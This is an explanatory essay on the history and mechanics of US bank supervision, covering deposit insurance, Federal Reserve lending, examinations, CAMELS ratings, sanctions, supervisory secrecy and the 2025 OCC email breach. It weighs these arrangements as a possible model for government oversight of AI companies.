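# Deposit insurance in exchange for bank examination as a model for AI oversight

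## What did banks get from the government, and what did they give in return?

Almost every bank in the United States has two kinds of support from the federal government. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a government agency, promises to repay the bank's depositors, up to a limit, if the bank fails. The Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, stands ready to lend to the bank when it runs short of cash. The bank, for its part, lets government examiners read its confidential records, question its staff and tell its managers what to fix. The arrangement looks like an exchange, and we can call it one until we have checked that description against the history.

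Some people who work on AI governance have recently proposed a similar exchange for AI. The companies that train the most capable AI systems use them internally before releasing them to the public, and governments learn about this use mostly from what the companies choose to disclose. In banking, government officials have been reading firms' private records for more than 160 years. How useful the comparison is depends partly on what banks received, what they gave up, and whether one was really given in exchange for the other.

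### Bank runs and two remedies

A bank takes in money that depositors can withdraw at any time, and lends most of it to people who will repay over years. Suppose a bank has $10 in cash and $90 in loans. It owes its depositors $90, so it is solvent, and the remaining $10 belongs to its shareholders. Then a rumour leads depositors to withdraw their money. The first $10 of withdrawals uses up the cash, and to pay anyone else the bank must sell its loans quickly, to buyers who know it has no choice. If they offer 80 cents on the dollar, selling all the loans brings in $72, which is $8 less than the bank still owes its depositors.

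| | Ordinary day | After a forced sale |
|---|---|---|
| Cash raised or in hand | $10 | $82 |
| Loans | $90 | $0 |
| Total owed to depositors | $90 | $90 |
| Left for shareholders | $10 | –$8 |

The bank can now pay out only $82 of the $90 it owed when the run began. Depositors who came early are paid in full, and those at the back of the queue lose the last $8. With these numbers, the bank falls short if its loans sell for less than about 89 cents on the dollar, since 10 + 90*p* is less than 90 whenever *p* is less than 8/9. So a depositor who is quite sure the loans are good still has reason to run if she expects others to, which is why reassurance does so little once a queue has formed.

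Runs also spread from bank to bank. According to the FDIC's history of the early 1930s, people in many places tried to withdraw their deposits in cash after a wave of bank failures in late 1930. Banks preparing for withdrawals stopped lending and sold assets. That left less cash in the community and lowered the price of assets other banks held, so more banks closed, and depositors elsewhere became more willing to believe the next rumour.

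Deposit insurance removes depositors' reason to rush to withdraw their money, because the government will repay them whatever happens to the bank. It also makes them indifferent to what the bank does with their money, a problem insurers have had to deal with ever since. Central-bank lending gives the bank cash to meet withdrawals. The Federal Reserve lends against collateral through its discount window. In the example above, borrowing $80 against its $90 of loans would let the bank pay off every depositor without selling anything. This helps only if the loans are sound, so a lender that accepts them as security needs some way of knowing what they are worth. An insurer does too, because it must cover the shortfall if they turn out to be worth little.

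### Supervision, regulation and the three agencies

Finding out what a bank's loans are worth is part of supervision, a word people often use interchangeably with regulation. Regulation sets general rules for every bank of a given kind. Supervision is continuing oversight of individual banks by officials who can demand information and judge what has to change. A regulation might require all banks to fund a certain share of their assets with shareholders' money. A supervisor might tell the managers of a bank that easily meets this requirement that they have lent too much to property developers in a single county, although no rule forbids it.

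Peter Conti-Brown, who teaches financial regulation at the Wharton School, and the financial historian Sean Vanatta traced the growth of bank supervision in *Private Finance, Public Power* (2025). Their related article, *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision* (2025), compares two descriptions that the Federal Reserve has published of its own job. The 2016 description presents supervision as monitoring and examining banks so that they follow the rules and operate soundly. The 1954 description lists eleven functions, including requiring managers to correct unsound conditions and giving advice to small banks that ask for it. Conti-Brown and Vanatta think the older description is more accurate. Daniel Tarullo, who once oversaw supervision at the Federal Reserve, seems to agree. In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, he calls supervision "unquestionably something more than enforcement" of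 statutes and regulations.

Banks give up more than privacy. A firm that faces only published rules can satisfy the government by complying with them, but supervisors can demand changes from a bank that has complied with every rule. Randal Quarles, Tarullo's successor at the Federal Reserve, complained in 2020 that supervision of this kind "sits uncomfortably with the responsibilities of government in a democracy", and many bankers agree.

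Three federal agencies supervise banks, and a bank's supervisor depends on its charter, the licence to operate that it gets from either the federal government or a state. As Menand (2021) explains in *Why Supervise Banks?*, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervises federally chartered, or "national", banks. The Federal Reserve supervises state-chartered banks that are members of the Federal Reserve System, along with the holding companies that own banks. The FDIC supervises state-chartered banks that are not members, and it insures deposits at all three kinds of bank. State authorities also supervise the banks they charter.

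Hardly anyone defends this three-agency structure as a design. Marriner Eccles, who chaired the Federal Reserve Board under Franklin Roosevelt, wanted the Federal Reserve to do the whole job and would stay on only if the president supported an overhaul, according to American Affairs' *The Politics of Bank Supervision*. In 1947, former president Herbert Hoover led a commission to tidy up the structure, according to a Cato Institute review of Conti-Brown and Vanatta's book. All three agencies survived both efforts. Each had grown out of a different benefit that the government had given banks, and whether these arrangements can be called an exchange depends a good deal on the order in which the benefits arrived.

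### Charters and notes, 1863 to 1913

For decades before the Civil War, states experimented with bank examiners, and a few with insurance funds, the first of which New York set up in 1829. The federal government began examining banks regularly only during the war, for reasons that had little to do with depositors. Until then, most of the country's paper money had been notes issued by individual state-chartered banks, and this system broke down under the strain of financing the war. Congress created a class of national banks through the National Banking Act of 1863, which it replaced with a fuller version the next year.

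A national bank received a federal charter and the right to issue notes that passed as money. In return, it had to deposit United States bonds with the Treasury to back the notes, report its condition in detail every quarter for publication in its home-town newspaper, and open its books to an examiner whenever the new Comptroller of the Currency chose to send one. If the bank failed, its shareholders could lose their investment and then have to pay in as much again.

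The examiners soon looked at much more than the notes. In the reports that Conti-Brown and Vanatta found in the National Archives, examiners commented on the president's wealth, the cashier's competence, the state of the loans, and whether the safe had burglar-proof doors. Some bankers resented the visits. In the early 1870s a New York magazine, the *Financier*, even claimed that the law had never created the office of bank examiner.

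Examiners had little power to make bankers follow their advice. The Comptroller could close a bank that had broken one of the Act's requirements, but this was a severe penalty for a modest breach and might leave a town without credit. Tarullo explains that if a bank behaved imprudently but stayed within the law, the Comptroller had no legal response at all. Short of closing a bank, Conti-Brown and Vanatta write, examiners "could only guide, nudge, and cajole". The country also had only 42 national bank examiners for 3,759 national banks in 1892, or about 90 banks each.

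The government also promised depositors nothing on the basis of these visits. Comptroller John Jay Knox told Congress in 1881 that it could properly impose general restrictions on banks without becoming "the guardian of the bank" or answering for how managers handled the bank's funds. This position was defensible while notes were a bank's main debt to the public, but became less so as Americans began keeping their money in accounts. The country held about $1.70 in deposits for every dollar of circulating currency in 1867, five dollars by 1890, and more than ten by 1914. The bonds at the Treasury secured notes but not deposits, so depositors had good reason to exchange their deposits for notes at any sign of trouble.

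In the panic of 1873, the Comptroller could charter, examine and close banks, but these powers didn't help because the banks needed cash and he had none to lend. Instead, the New York Clearinghouse, a private association of banks, pooled its members' reserves. It refused to pool reserves again in later panics, and the severe crises of 1893 and 1907 spread across the country.

### Lending in return for information, 1913 to 1933

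Congress supplied the missing money through the Federal Reserve Act of 1913. The Act created regional Reserve Banks, which could lend to a member bank by "rediscounting", or taking over loans the bank had made to its customers and advancing cash against them. National banks had to become members, while state banks could choose whether to join.

Bankers now had a federal overseer they wanted to borrow from, and they gave it information in return. The Reserve Banks would take only loans they considered acceptable, so they asked for credit files and the borrowers' balance sheets. The Reserve Banks of San Francisco and Atlanta drew up special forms for citrus growers, so a Florida bank hoping to borrow in Atlanta had to get its orange farmers to keep proper cost accounts. The Federal Reserve Board stated in 1918 that the main object of its examinations was "to obtain more detailed information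 as to credits". The Reserve Banks wanted to protect their own money. Conti-Brown and Vanatta stress how far this differed from the Comptroller's reason for examining banks, which was to see that they obeyed their charters.

Thousands of state banks never joined the arrangement. More than 600 banks a year had failed during the 1920s, most of them small and rural, without causing much concern in Washington. The number rose to 1,350 in 1930, 2,293 in 1931 and about 4,000 in 1933. Depositors lost $540 million in 1933, a little over 2 per cent of all deposits in commercial banks. The Federal Reserve did little at the start of the crisis. One reason, according to the FDIC's history, is that most of the banks that failed in 1930 were nonmembers, "for which Federal Reserve officials felt no responsibility". The Federal Reserve's interest in banks came from lending to them, and it evidently took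 less interest in those to which it did not lend.

Hoover's administration tried to help banks with emergency loans from a new agency, the Reconstruction Finance Corporation. By the end of 1932, the agency had authorised almost $900 million for more than 4,000 banks. But Congress ordered it to publish the borrowers' names. Depositors took a bank's appearance on the list as a sign of weakness and often rushed to withdraw their money, so many banks stopped asking for help.

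On 6 March 1933, two days after his inauguration, Roosevelt closed every bank in the country by order. Federal officials licensed the sound member banks to reopen, and the states did the same for nonmembers. About 4,000 banks never reopened. Conti-Brown and Vanatta treat this "bank holiday" as the turning point. The administration had staked its credibility on the examiners' judgment and had more or less guaranteed the banks it allowed to open, although no statute yet required it to pay anyone.

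### Insurance in return for examination, 1933 to 1980

The Banking Act of 1933, which Roosevelt signed on 16 June, created the FDIC and a temporary insurance fund. The fund was to open on 1 January 1934 and cover each depositor up to $2,500. Licensed banks in the Federal Reserve System had to join. State banks outside the system could join once the state authority had certified that they were solvent and the FDIC had examined and approved them.

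This left the new corporation with almost 8,000 banks to examine in three months with a hastily assembled staff. By the end of the year, it had approved 83 per cent of the 7,834 nonmember banks that applied and rejected 12 per cent, and nearly all the rest were awaiting a decision. When the fund opened, it covered 13,201 banks, including 90 per cent of the country's commercial banks. An FDIC timeline, *The 1930's*, credits the Act with bringing all commercial banks under federal oversight for the first time. This slightly overstates the case, since a tenth of them were still outside the fund.

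The screening was not very strict. Congress wanted the FDIC to accept every solvent bank, and 35 per cent of the nonmember banks it admitted had less capital than its own standard of 10 per cent of deposits. Examiners returned to the weak banks during the first half of 1934 and pressed them to raise more capital, much of which came from the Reconstruction Finance Corporation. By the end of the year the share of undercapitalised banks had fallen to 13 per cent. The first insured bank to fail, in East Peoria, Illinois, closed in May, and Mrs Lydia Lobsiger received the first insurance payment, of $1,250. Congress doubled the limit on cover to $5,000 from July.

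The permanent scheme came with the Banking Act of 1935. The FDIC's staff had calculated that, to cover depositors' losses between 1865 and 1934, banks would have had to pay about one-third of 1 per cent of their total deposits each year, or $3.33 per $1,000. Without the worst crisis years, the figure fell to one-twelfth of 1 per cent, or about 83 cents per $1,000. Bankers wanted a low rate, and Leo Crowley, the FDIC's chairman, proposed the lower figure.

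Crowley defended the discount by arguing that recent reforms had made banks safer. According to the FDIC's history, his plan combined the low rate with stricter conditions for new banks and wider authority over existing ones, and Congress enacted it with few changes. The FDIC now had to weigh an applicant's capital, earnings prospects, quality of management and usefulness to the community. State nonmember banks needed the FDIC's approval to open a branch or reduce their capital. If any insured bank persisted in unsafe practices, the FDIC could end its insurance. The low rate and the added authority make sense together, because an insurer that charges well below its historical losses needs a way to keep future losses down, though no one at the time seems to have described oversight as the other three-quarters of the premium.

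Bankers also bargained over the terms. The 1933 Act would eventually have required any state bank that wanted to keep its insurance to join the Federal Reserve System, and the state banks objected. In 1935 Congress limited the requirement to banks with more than $1 million in deposits and delayed it until 1941. In 1939 it dropped the requirement. A state bank could thus have federal insurance, and an FDIC examiner, without joining the Federal Reserve.

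Only Federal Reserve members had ordinary access to the discount window until Congress passed the Monetary Control Act of 1980, which opened it to nonmember banks and most other institutions that take deposits. The same Act made those institutions subject to the Federal Reserve's reserve requirements.

### Was it a bargain?

The history of American banking only partly fits the model of an ordinary exchange, in which each party gives something up to get something and either could have declined.

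Federal examiners were inspecting national banks seventy years before the federal government insured any deposits, so those banks cannot have opened their books in return for deposit insurance. Congress rejected scores of proposals for federal deposit insurance in the four decades before it was adopted, according to a Cato Institute essay on the New Deal.

Many bankers did not want the deposit insurance they had supposedly bargained for. The president of the American Bankers Association called it "unsound, unscientific and dangerous", and when the bill passed, the association urged its members to telegraph Roosevelt and ask for a veto. Larger banks disliked it most. The Treasury secretary also opposed it, and Roosevelt himself had said it would never work. It passed because voters wanted it and because bankers had a poor reputation after three years of bank failures and some ugly disclosures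 about their securities dealings. The association's executive council endorsed the temporary scheme in April 1934, but that was after the law had passed, so it does not show that bankers had agreed to a deal.

Twenty-one commercial banks and 169 mutual savings banks left the temporary insurance fund when Congress gave them the chance in the summer of 1934. The savings banks could legally restrict withdrawals, so they had less to fear from runs. For an ordinary commercial bank, staying out was already becoming a poor idea. Congress required insured banks to display a sign saying they were insured, so that customers would notice where it was missing. By the end of 1934, insured banks held 98 per cent of the assets of all licensed commercial banks. Deposits are now insured up to $250,000, and a bank that sought household deposits without insurance would be asking people to take a risk they could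 avoid at an insured bank. Most banks therefore have little practical choice, and it may be more accurate to call examination a condition of being in the business than part of a voluntary exchange.

Menand agrees that there was a settlement, but thinks it concerned the creation of money. He considers this a public function that the government has contracted out to specially chartered private banks, which supervisors oversee. The settlement then dates back to the Civil War, and deposit insurance is a later addition. Conti-Brown and Vanatta reply that this credits legislators with foresight they did not have. By the 1870s few examination reports dealt at length with the issue of banknotes, and the government then added agencies one crisis at a time. They also use the phrase "corporatist bargain", but for a never-ending negotiation over who will bear the losses that bankers cannot. Their account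 of the history is more convincing. But Menand's view raises a problem for applying the model to another industry. If banks owe the government access because it has delegated a public function to them, a company with no such function does not obviously owe the same.

A narrower claim about leverage holds despite these objections. Conti-Brown and Vanatta show in their book, as Tarullo reads it, that what the early Federal Reserve could demand of banks depended on its power to offer or withhold loans, and that the power to grant or revoke insurance did the same for the FDIC. The Comptroller's experience supports this. He had a legal right to enter banks from the 1860s but so little other leverage that one holder of the office, Lawrence Murray, told Congress in 1908 that he wished to stop being "a common scold". The Reserve Banks obtained borrowers' balance sheets because they had money to lend,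 and the FDIC got examiners into nearly 8,000 state banks within three months because those banks had applied for insurance. The word "exchange" is close to literally true for those state banks in the autumn of 1933, but it is mostly a figure of speech for national banks, which had been receiving federal examiners for seventy years.

The banks that applied in 1933 did so during the worst banking collapse in the country's history, so their eagerness doesn't show how much access banks would have given in return for the same offer in a quiet year. The government also had the most leverage when a bank was joining the fund. After that, the FDIC's main means of enforcement was to end the bank's insurance, which would have risked causing the kind of run that insurance exists to prevent. Tarullo observes that the early agencies had to build supervision on legal remedies that were often too drastic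 to use, and the FDIC had in effect inherited this problem from the Comptroller. In 1966 Congress gave the agencies milder powers to order a bank to stop an unsafe practice and remove the officials responsible, and it added fines in 1978. Examiners could then press a bank to change its practices without first threatening its insurance.

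## What do bank examiners do, and how are a bank's secrets protected?

Examiners have to find a risky practice before they can press a bank to drop it. American banks must now follow rules on capital, liquidity, loans to insiders and much else, which fill half a dozen volumes of federal regulations. If a bank complies with all of them, it is not obvious what risky practices are left for an examiner to find.

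### What the rules miss

A banking agency wants to limit the risk that a bank will fail, but, as Tarullo points out, nobody can observe that risk directly. If a rule allowed each bank a 1 per cent chance of failure, the agency could not tell which banks complied. Agencies therefore regulate things they can observe and hope that these track the risk. The main one is capital, the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its shareholders and absorbs losses before they reach depositors.

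Capital rules give each type of asset a weight, based largely on how such assets have performed in the past. Suppose a bank needs $8 of capital for every $100 of weighted assets. A $100 loan with a weight of 100 per cent requires $8 of capital, and one with a weight of 50 per cent requires $4. But loans with the same weight are not equally risky, and the riskier ones usually pay more interest. A bank that picks the riskier loans takes more risk without having to hold more capital.

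Tarullo's best example concerns credit lines, which are promises to lend a customer up to a certain amount on request. The first international capital rules, which the American agencies adopted, gave lines of up to one year a weight of zero and longer lines a weight of 50 per cent. Banks had to hold $8 of capital for every $100 of weighted credit, so a two-year line of $100 million required $4 million of capital, while a 364-day line required none. Banks responded by writing a large share of their lines for just under a year. The zero weight had presumably made sense for the mix of lines that regulators had seen before, some of them very short. It made less sense once so many lines were close to the one-year limit, where the risk was highest among lines with a zero weight. The banks were all obeying the rule, and the public could not see what they were doing, but two supervisors at the Federal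 Reserve Bank of New York noticed and wrote about it.

After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, regulators imposed charges on all committed credit lines. Tarullo reports hearing that some banks now offer more lines that are formally "uncommitted", while informally assuring customers that the money will be available. He more or less admits that this is hearsay. But banks do not formally report uncommitted lines to regulators, so if the practice is common, only someone inside a bank is likely to notice it.

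Banks can also undermine a capital rule without trying to. The risk weight on a mortgage is based on the assumption that the lender checked whether the borrower could afford it. A bank's balance sheet shows outsiders how much it has lent on property, but not how carefully. Careless loans may perform well for years, until house prices fall or people lose their jobs. A bank can also accumulate them quickly, because it can move money from one kind of lending to another much faster than a manufacturer can convert a factory.

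Regulators have tried the leverage ratio, a cruder rule that is harder to game. It ignores risk weights and requires capital in proportion to total assets. But it requires as much capital against a Treasury bill as against an unsecured startup loan of the same size, so most regulators use it only as a backup. They could instead raise the weighted requirements for every bank, to allow for the few that evade them. Tarullo thinks it costs less to send examiners to find those few.

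Three economists he cites, Thomas Eisenbach, David Lucca and Robert Townsend, distinguish rules from supervision by the evidence each requires. A rule needs facts that the authorities can verify, such as a capital ratio, while supervisors can act on things they have only observed, such as a risk manager who cannot explain his own model.

Tarullo proposes that supervisors should protect the level of safety that the rule-makers intended, and not quietly demand more. This would meet some of the bankers' complaints about discretion. But the agencies have never adopted this principle, or any other as definite, and Congress has never told them how safe they should make banks. As a result, when a bank fails after following the rules, people can nearly always blame its supervisors without first agreeing on what the supervisors should have done. The proposal also gives little help where no rule exists,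 because supervisors still have to decide for themselves how much risk is too much.

### One examination

Suppose an FDIC team is about to examine a state-chartered bank with $2 billion in assets that has recently tripled its lending to property developers. The bank has plenty of capital and no known rule violations.

The bank cannot turn the team away. Federal law lets the agencies read a bank's books, take testimony under oath and subpoena witnesses, as Menand explains. In practice, an examination begins with a request for documents. The team would probably ask this bank for its lending policies, a breakdown of its loans and the minutes of its board. Examiners also ask for sensitive material. SIFMA's *For Examiner Eyes Only*, a statement from a securities industry trade association, mentions succession plans for the chief executive, merger proposals and "roadmaps to the institution's cybersecurity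 defenses".

Examiners next interview the bank's managers about how they reached their decisions, because competence is hard to judge from documents. A full examination looks mainly at the managers' competence, the quality of the assets and the bank's compliance with the law, according to STL.News' *Fed Eases Examination Rules for Community Banks* (2026). Michael Hsu, a former acting Comptroller of the Currency, has called supervision a "craft" that requires "a nose for b.s.", among other things.

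Other members of the team read loan files. Suppose one examiner picks a $10 million loan to a developer, secured on land that the bank valued two years ago at $12.5 million. Land prices in the county have since fallen by a quarter, so the land is now worth about $9.4 million, less than the loan. To an outsider, the loan looks sound because the developer has never missed a payment, but the file shows that the bank lent him the money to pay the interest. If the examiner finds the same thing in file after file, she has learned something about the bank that she could not have learned from its capital ratio.

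The team then rates the bank under the CAMELS system, which the agencies set up after Congress told them in 1978 to adopt uniform examination standards. The letters stand for capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Usually once a year, examiners score each from 1 (the best) to 5 and give the bank a composite score on the same scale. Our bank might get a 2 for capital but 3s for asset quality and management.

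A poorly rated bank pays more for its deposit insurance and must seek approval before it changes its directors or senior managers. Since 1999, the rating, which is confidential and rests largely on examiners' judgment, has also affected which businesses a banking group may enter, including investment banking. That year, Congress let commercial banks and investment banks belong to the same group again, but required the group's insured banks to be "well managed", which it defined as a composite rating of 1 or 2 or the equivalent.

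The rating shows the bank's managers how worried the examiners are. To make them fix a particular weakness, examiners issue a supervisory finding, formally a "matter requiring attention". In August 2026 the OCC (the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency) and the FDIC finalised a rule that narrows the grounds for a finding, to focus supervision on material financial risks. National Law Review's *OCC and FDIC Finalize Rules to Refocus Bank Supervision* (2026) explains that the bank's practice must depart from generally accepted standards of prudent operation, and examiners must reasonably expect it to do the bank material harm or threaten the insurance fund. They may also issue a finding when a bank has broken a banking law. For lesser weaknesses they can make an "observation", which the bank is free to ignore. The stale valuations would probably justify a finding, given how much this bank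 has lent to developers, but an untidy policy manual probably would not.

The bank would now draw up a plan, order new valuations and perhaps set money aside for losses, and the examiners would check later that it had done so. Managers who think the examiners are wrong can argue with them. In 1992 a federal appeals court described the relationship between banks and examiners as "extensive and informal" and observed that disputes very rarely end in formal action. Banks can also appeal within the agency, but Julie Andersen Hill, in a study that Menand cites, found that they hardly ever do. This may be because examiners and bankers usually reach a sensible agreement, or because bankers don't want to annoy examiners who will return next year.

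### Visitors and residents

A full examination team would visit the imaginary bank every 12 or 18 months. The longer interval is for smaller banks with good ratings and plenty of capital, so a poor score for management could disqualify our bank. In September 2026 the agencies raised the asset limit for the 18-month cycle from $3 billion to $6 billion, which may give nearly 200 more banks the longer interval (Perera, 2026, *Regulators Expand Examination Cycle For More Banks*).

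Eighteen months between visits is a long time for a business that can change direction as fast as Tarullo describes. The agencies monitor banks remotely in the meantime, which should catch a sudden rise in lending to developers, because the bank reports how much it lends. Remote monitoring is much less likely to catch a decline in the quality of the valuations, which is a reason to keep sending examiners to read the files.

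The agencies assign a permanent team of examiners to each of the largest banks, and its members work at desks inside the bank every day. They can ask about a new product while the bank is still designing it, and raise a concern in conversation long before it becomes a finding. They also spend far more time with the bank's staff than a visiting team does, which may make it harder to keep their distance.

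Examiners of both kinds used to read a bank's records on its premises, but SIFMA describes the process as increasingly digital. Remote work saves travel and lets a specialist in one city look at files from another. It also puts copies of a bank's most sensitive documents on government computers.

### Sanctions large and small

If the bank does nothing about a finding, examiners can use formal powers, most of which Congress added long after it created deposit insurance.

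| Power | Since | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Ending deposit insurance | 1935 | Closes most banks in all but name |
| Cease-and-desist order | 1966 | Makes the bank stop an unsafe practice |
| Removal of officers | 1966, widened in 1978 | Costs the people responsible their jobs |
| Fines | 1978 | Make the practice less profitable |
| Mandatory action as capital falls | 1991 | Obliges the agency itself to respond |

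Examiners' oldest and most severe power, ending a bank's insurance, gave them little leverage on its own because its force depended on how likely the bank thought the FDIC was to use it. Suppose a risky practice earns a bank's owners $2 million a year, and losing their insurance would cost them $100 million. The threat deters them only if they think there is more than a 2 per cent chance that the FDIC will carry it out. In general, a threat works when *p* × *L* is greater than *G*, where *p* is the chance that the agency acts, *L* is what the bank loses if it does, and *G* is what the bank gains from the practice.

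For most offences the owners could reasonably put *p* very low, because ending the insurance could start a run. A fine of $3 million is much smaller than a loss of $100 million, but if the owners think there is an 80 per cent chance of having to pay it, the expected cost is $2.4 million, and they would do better to stop. The threat to end the insurance becomes believable when a bank is already close to failure, which is usually too late for it to do much good.

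Examiners get some of their leverage from decisions that are not formally sanctions. A bank needs the agencies' permission to merge with another bank, and the agencies may refuse because they have doubts about its managers. Mergers are often urgent, so a bank that wants one may hurry to address a finding it had put off. The agency loses little by delaying approval, which makes this threat more credible than the threat to end the bank's insurance. The Federal Reserve can also refuse, without giving a reason, to lend to a bank, though refusing during a run would be about as drastic as closing the bank.

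The 1991 law dealt with a different problem. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, when many specialised mortgage lenders failed, supervisors often put off closing insolvent institutions while losses grew. Congress therefore told the agencies to sort banks into categories by capital and to take certain measures as a bank fell from one category to the next. This brings *p* in the formula closer to 1, because the agency has less choice. But the trigger is capital, so the law works only as well as capital measures a bank's condition. Silicon Valley Bank's reported capital was well above the minimum shortly before it failed.

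Agencies rarely use these formal powers. Menand thinks they seldom need to because the powers are so extensive. He may be right about many banks, since a manager who knows that examiners can fine him has good reason to settle early. But supervisors who were too reluctant to act would also take few formal actions, so we cannot tell from the number of orders issued which explanation is right.

### Who owns an examination report?

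Agency regulations treat examiners' work, including the report on a bank's examination, as government property, and the restrictions still apply when the bank holds the report. According to OCC's *Bank Supervision* (2026), current rules require a national bank to get the agency's approval before disclosing such information, with some exceptions. The rules also suggest that anyone who leaks it may face criminal penalties. The FDIC generally requires prior approval too, according to Orrick's *FDIC proposes expanded sharing of confidential information without prior approval* (2026).

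Outsiders are unlikely to get the report from the government. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, but its Exemption 8 lets agencies withhold bank examination reports and related material. In court, an agency can invoke the bank examination privilege to avoid handing over its exchanges with a bank. The law firm Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026) explains that the OCC has proposed to define confidential supervisory information by reference to these two protections. Under this definition, a bank's business plan would be confidential in the OCC's files, but the bank could show its own copy to anyone as long as it did not reveal what the examiners thought of the plan.

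The OCC's proposal, and a similar one from the FDIC, would also let banks share more without asking first. Under the OCC's proposal, a national bank could share its examiners' findings with a candidate for a senior post, provided that the board approves and the bank tells only one candidate at a time. The present rules are so tight that someone considering whether to run a troubled bank may have to accept the job without knowing those findings. The bank could also tell prospective merger partners, but no more than two for any one deal. The OCC also proposes to drop the references to criminal penalties.

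Most of the people on the list have business with the bank. The public would have to wait 25 years, which ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports is the limit on heightened protection under the OCC's plan.

### What secrecy protects, and what it hides

The OCC says that supervision depends on a candid exchange of information, which in turn depends on secrecy. This is plausible even though examiners can subpoena whatever they want, because a loan officer who has to hand over a valuation can still keep his doubts about it to himself. He is more likely to share them if he does not expect a newspaper to print them or a shareholder's lawyer to quote them.

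Secrecy also prevents examiners from starting runs. A published CAMELS rating of 4 could easily frighten depositors, as the list of Reconstruction Finance Corporation borrowers did in the early 1930s, and cause the failure that examiners were trying to prevent. Knowing this, examiners might be tempted to give the bank a better rating of 3.

The danger of runs comes mostly from uninsured depositors, however, since insured ones have little reason to care about the rating. Uninsured depositors also have the most to lose from not knowing it. If they could see a bank's rating slip from 2 to 3, some would move their money early, and managers might correct the weakness sooner to keep the rest. Secrecy removes this pressure but allows time to fix the bank quietly, which is worthwhile if supervisors use the time well. Otherwise, depositors will find out some other way, and by then the bank may be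 in worse condition.

Outsiders can seldom tell whether supervisors are using the time well. Tarullo writes that the public's window into supervision "usually cracks open only after a bank failure". Since 1991, an agency's inspector general has had to investigate any failure that causes a material loss to the insurance fund, and these reports describe what the examiners knew and did. Most concern small banks, because few large ones have failed. Washington Mutual's failure in 2008, the largest in American history, caused no loss to the fund because JPMorgan Chase took over its deposits. The public got what Tarullo considers essentially its first look at how the agencies supervise larger banks only after three sizeable ones failed in 2023.

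A record made up of failures is a poor basis for judging examiners, because when a bank fixes its problems after an examiner's warning and survives, the warning stays confidential. Researchers have tried to correct for this by studying large samples of banks, but they need examination ratings to do it, and most of those with access to the ratings work for or with the agencies. They may be fair-minded, but independent researchers cannot easily check their work.

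Some officials also object to the secrecy. Dailey reports in *Bank Director* magazine that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued in January 2026 that broad secrecy can hinder cooperation that would make banks safer. Senator Bill Hagerty asked the agencies to let banks disclose supervisory information to members of Congress in confidence. The request is modest, and it seems odd that a bank should need special permission to tell Congress how the government is treating it.

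### The breach at the Comptroller's office

Banks share their secrets with the government on the understanding that it will keep them confidential. On 11 February 2025, Microsoft warned the OCC that an administrative account was interacting strangely with OCC staff mailboxes. The next day, the OCC confirmed that someone was using the account without permission, and disabled it. On 8 April, the OCC (2025) notified Congress of a "major incident". The stolen emails included highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition that examiners used in their work. Rodney Hood, the acting Comptroller, blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies" at the agency.

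The intruders read OCC email for more than a year and a half while banks were sending the agency confidential documents. S&P Global dates the breach from May 2023. Finextra's *Major US banks dial down information sharing with OCC after email hack* gives June 2023 and puts the number of emails at more than 150,000. SIFMA's *Financial Groups Urge Administration to Address Pattern of Data Security Lapses* gives the trade associations' figure of over 148,000.

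In a letter of 14 April, two months after discovering the intrusion, the OCC (2025) told bank chief executives that the intruder had seen information supplied by banks as well as the agency's own. The OCC could not yet tell each bank which of its information had been exposed. It promised to notify any bank whose information it found in the stolen messages, and to give banks a list of the email domains involved so that they could work out what they might have sent.

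After the OCC was hacked, JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon stopped sharing information with it electronically, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan, BNY Limit Information Sharing With OCC After Hack* (2025). S&P Global reports that Bank of America did the same. Banks feared that criminals could use the stolen material to attack or blackmail them. A bank that stops emailing documents can still show them to an examiner in person, so this was not a refusal to be examined. But it suggests that even when a regulator has a legal right to see a firm's records, the firm has some say over how it shares them, and that a large firm will use that say when it stops trusting the regulator.

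In June 2025, several trade associations asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to have the agencies held to security standards like those banks must meet, and to let firms keep sensitive data in their own systems, according to Orrick's *Financial services industry trade groups pen letter to Treasury Secretary Bessent* (2025). In July 2026 the agencies granted a good part of this. Under the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC's *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach* (2026), a bank can tell examiners which of the requested documents it considers highly sensitive. These might include network diagrams, succession plans, and detailed results of tests in which hired hackers try to break in. Examiners can read them at the bank or directly on its systems, or accept a redacted version or a summary. The agencies also promised to notify affected banks of a serious breach within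 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had occurred and identifying those banks. The arrangement covers both small and large banks, according to the OCC bulletin *Examinations* (2026).

Examiners lose little by reading a document on the bank's own system, and doing so leaves nothing on a government server for the next intruder to steal. They give up more when they accept a summary, because the bank that writes it decides what to leave out. SIFMA and its allies recommend summaries, samples and excerpts on the grounds that examiners often don't need the details. That must sometimes be true, since an examiner can learn that a bank's defences are weak without having a detailed plan of them. But examiners found the 364-day credit lines by looking at details. The agencies still let examiners obtain the document itself if they decide they need it for their records and their superiors agree.

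## Why does an insurer of deposits need to examine banks?

In the simplest account of bank runs, deposit insurance costs nothing and needs no examiners, because once depositors stop running, sound banks do not fail and the insurer never has to pay. Luther and Hogan (2012), in *Deposit Insurance Is Not Free*, object that the FDIC's insurance has cost money in practice, and more of it over time. The simple account leaves out moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears part of the loss. Once deposits are insured, a bank's managers can take risks that would previously have driven depositors away.

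### What insurance does to a bank's choices

Suppose a bank has $100 of assets and owes insured depositors $95, which leaves $5 for its owners. Its managers can choose between two sets of loans. Ignoring interest, the safe loans will be worth $100 in a year. The risky ones will be worth either $115 or $80, with equal probability.

| | Safe loans | Risky loans, if they succeed | Risky loans, if they fail | Risky loans, on average |
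|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of assets | $100 | $115 | $80 | $97.50 |
| Depositors receive | $95 | $95 | $95 | $95 |
| Owners receive | $5 | $20 | $0 | $10 |
| Insurance fund pays | $0 | $0 | $15 | $7.50 |

The risky loans are a bad investment because on average they turn $100 into $97.50. But they double the owners' expected payout, since the owners keep all of the gain and the fund takes most of the loss. The depositors get $95 either way, so they have no reason to care which loans the bank makes.

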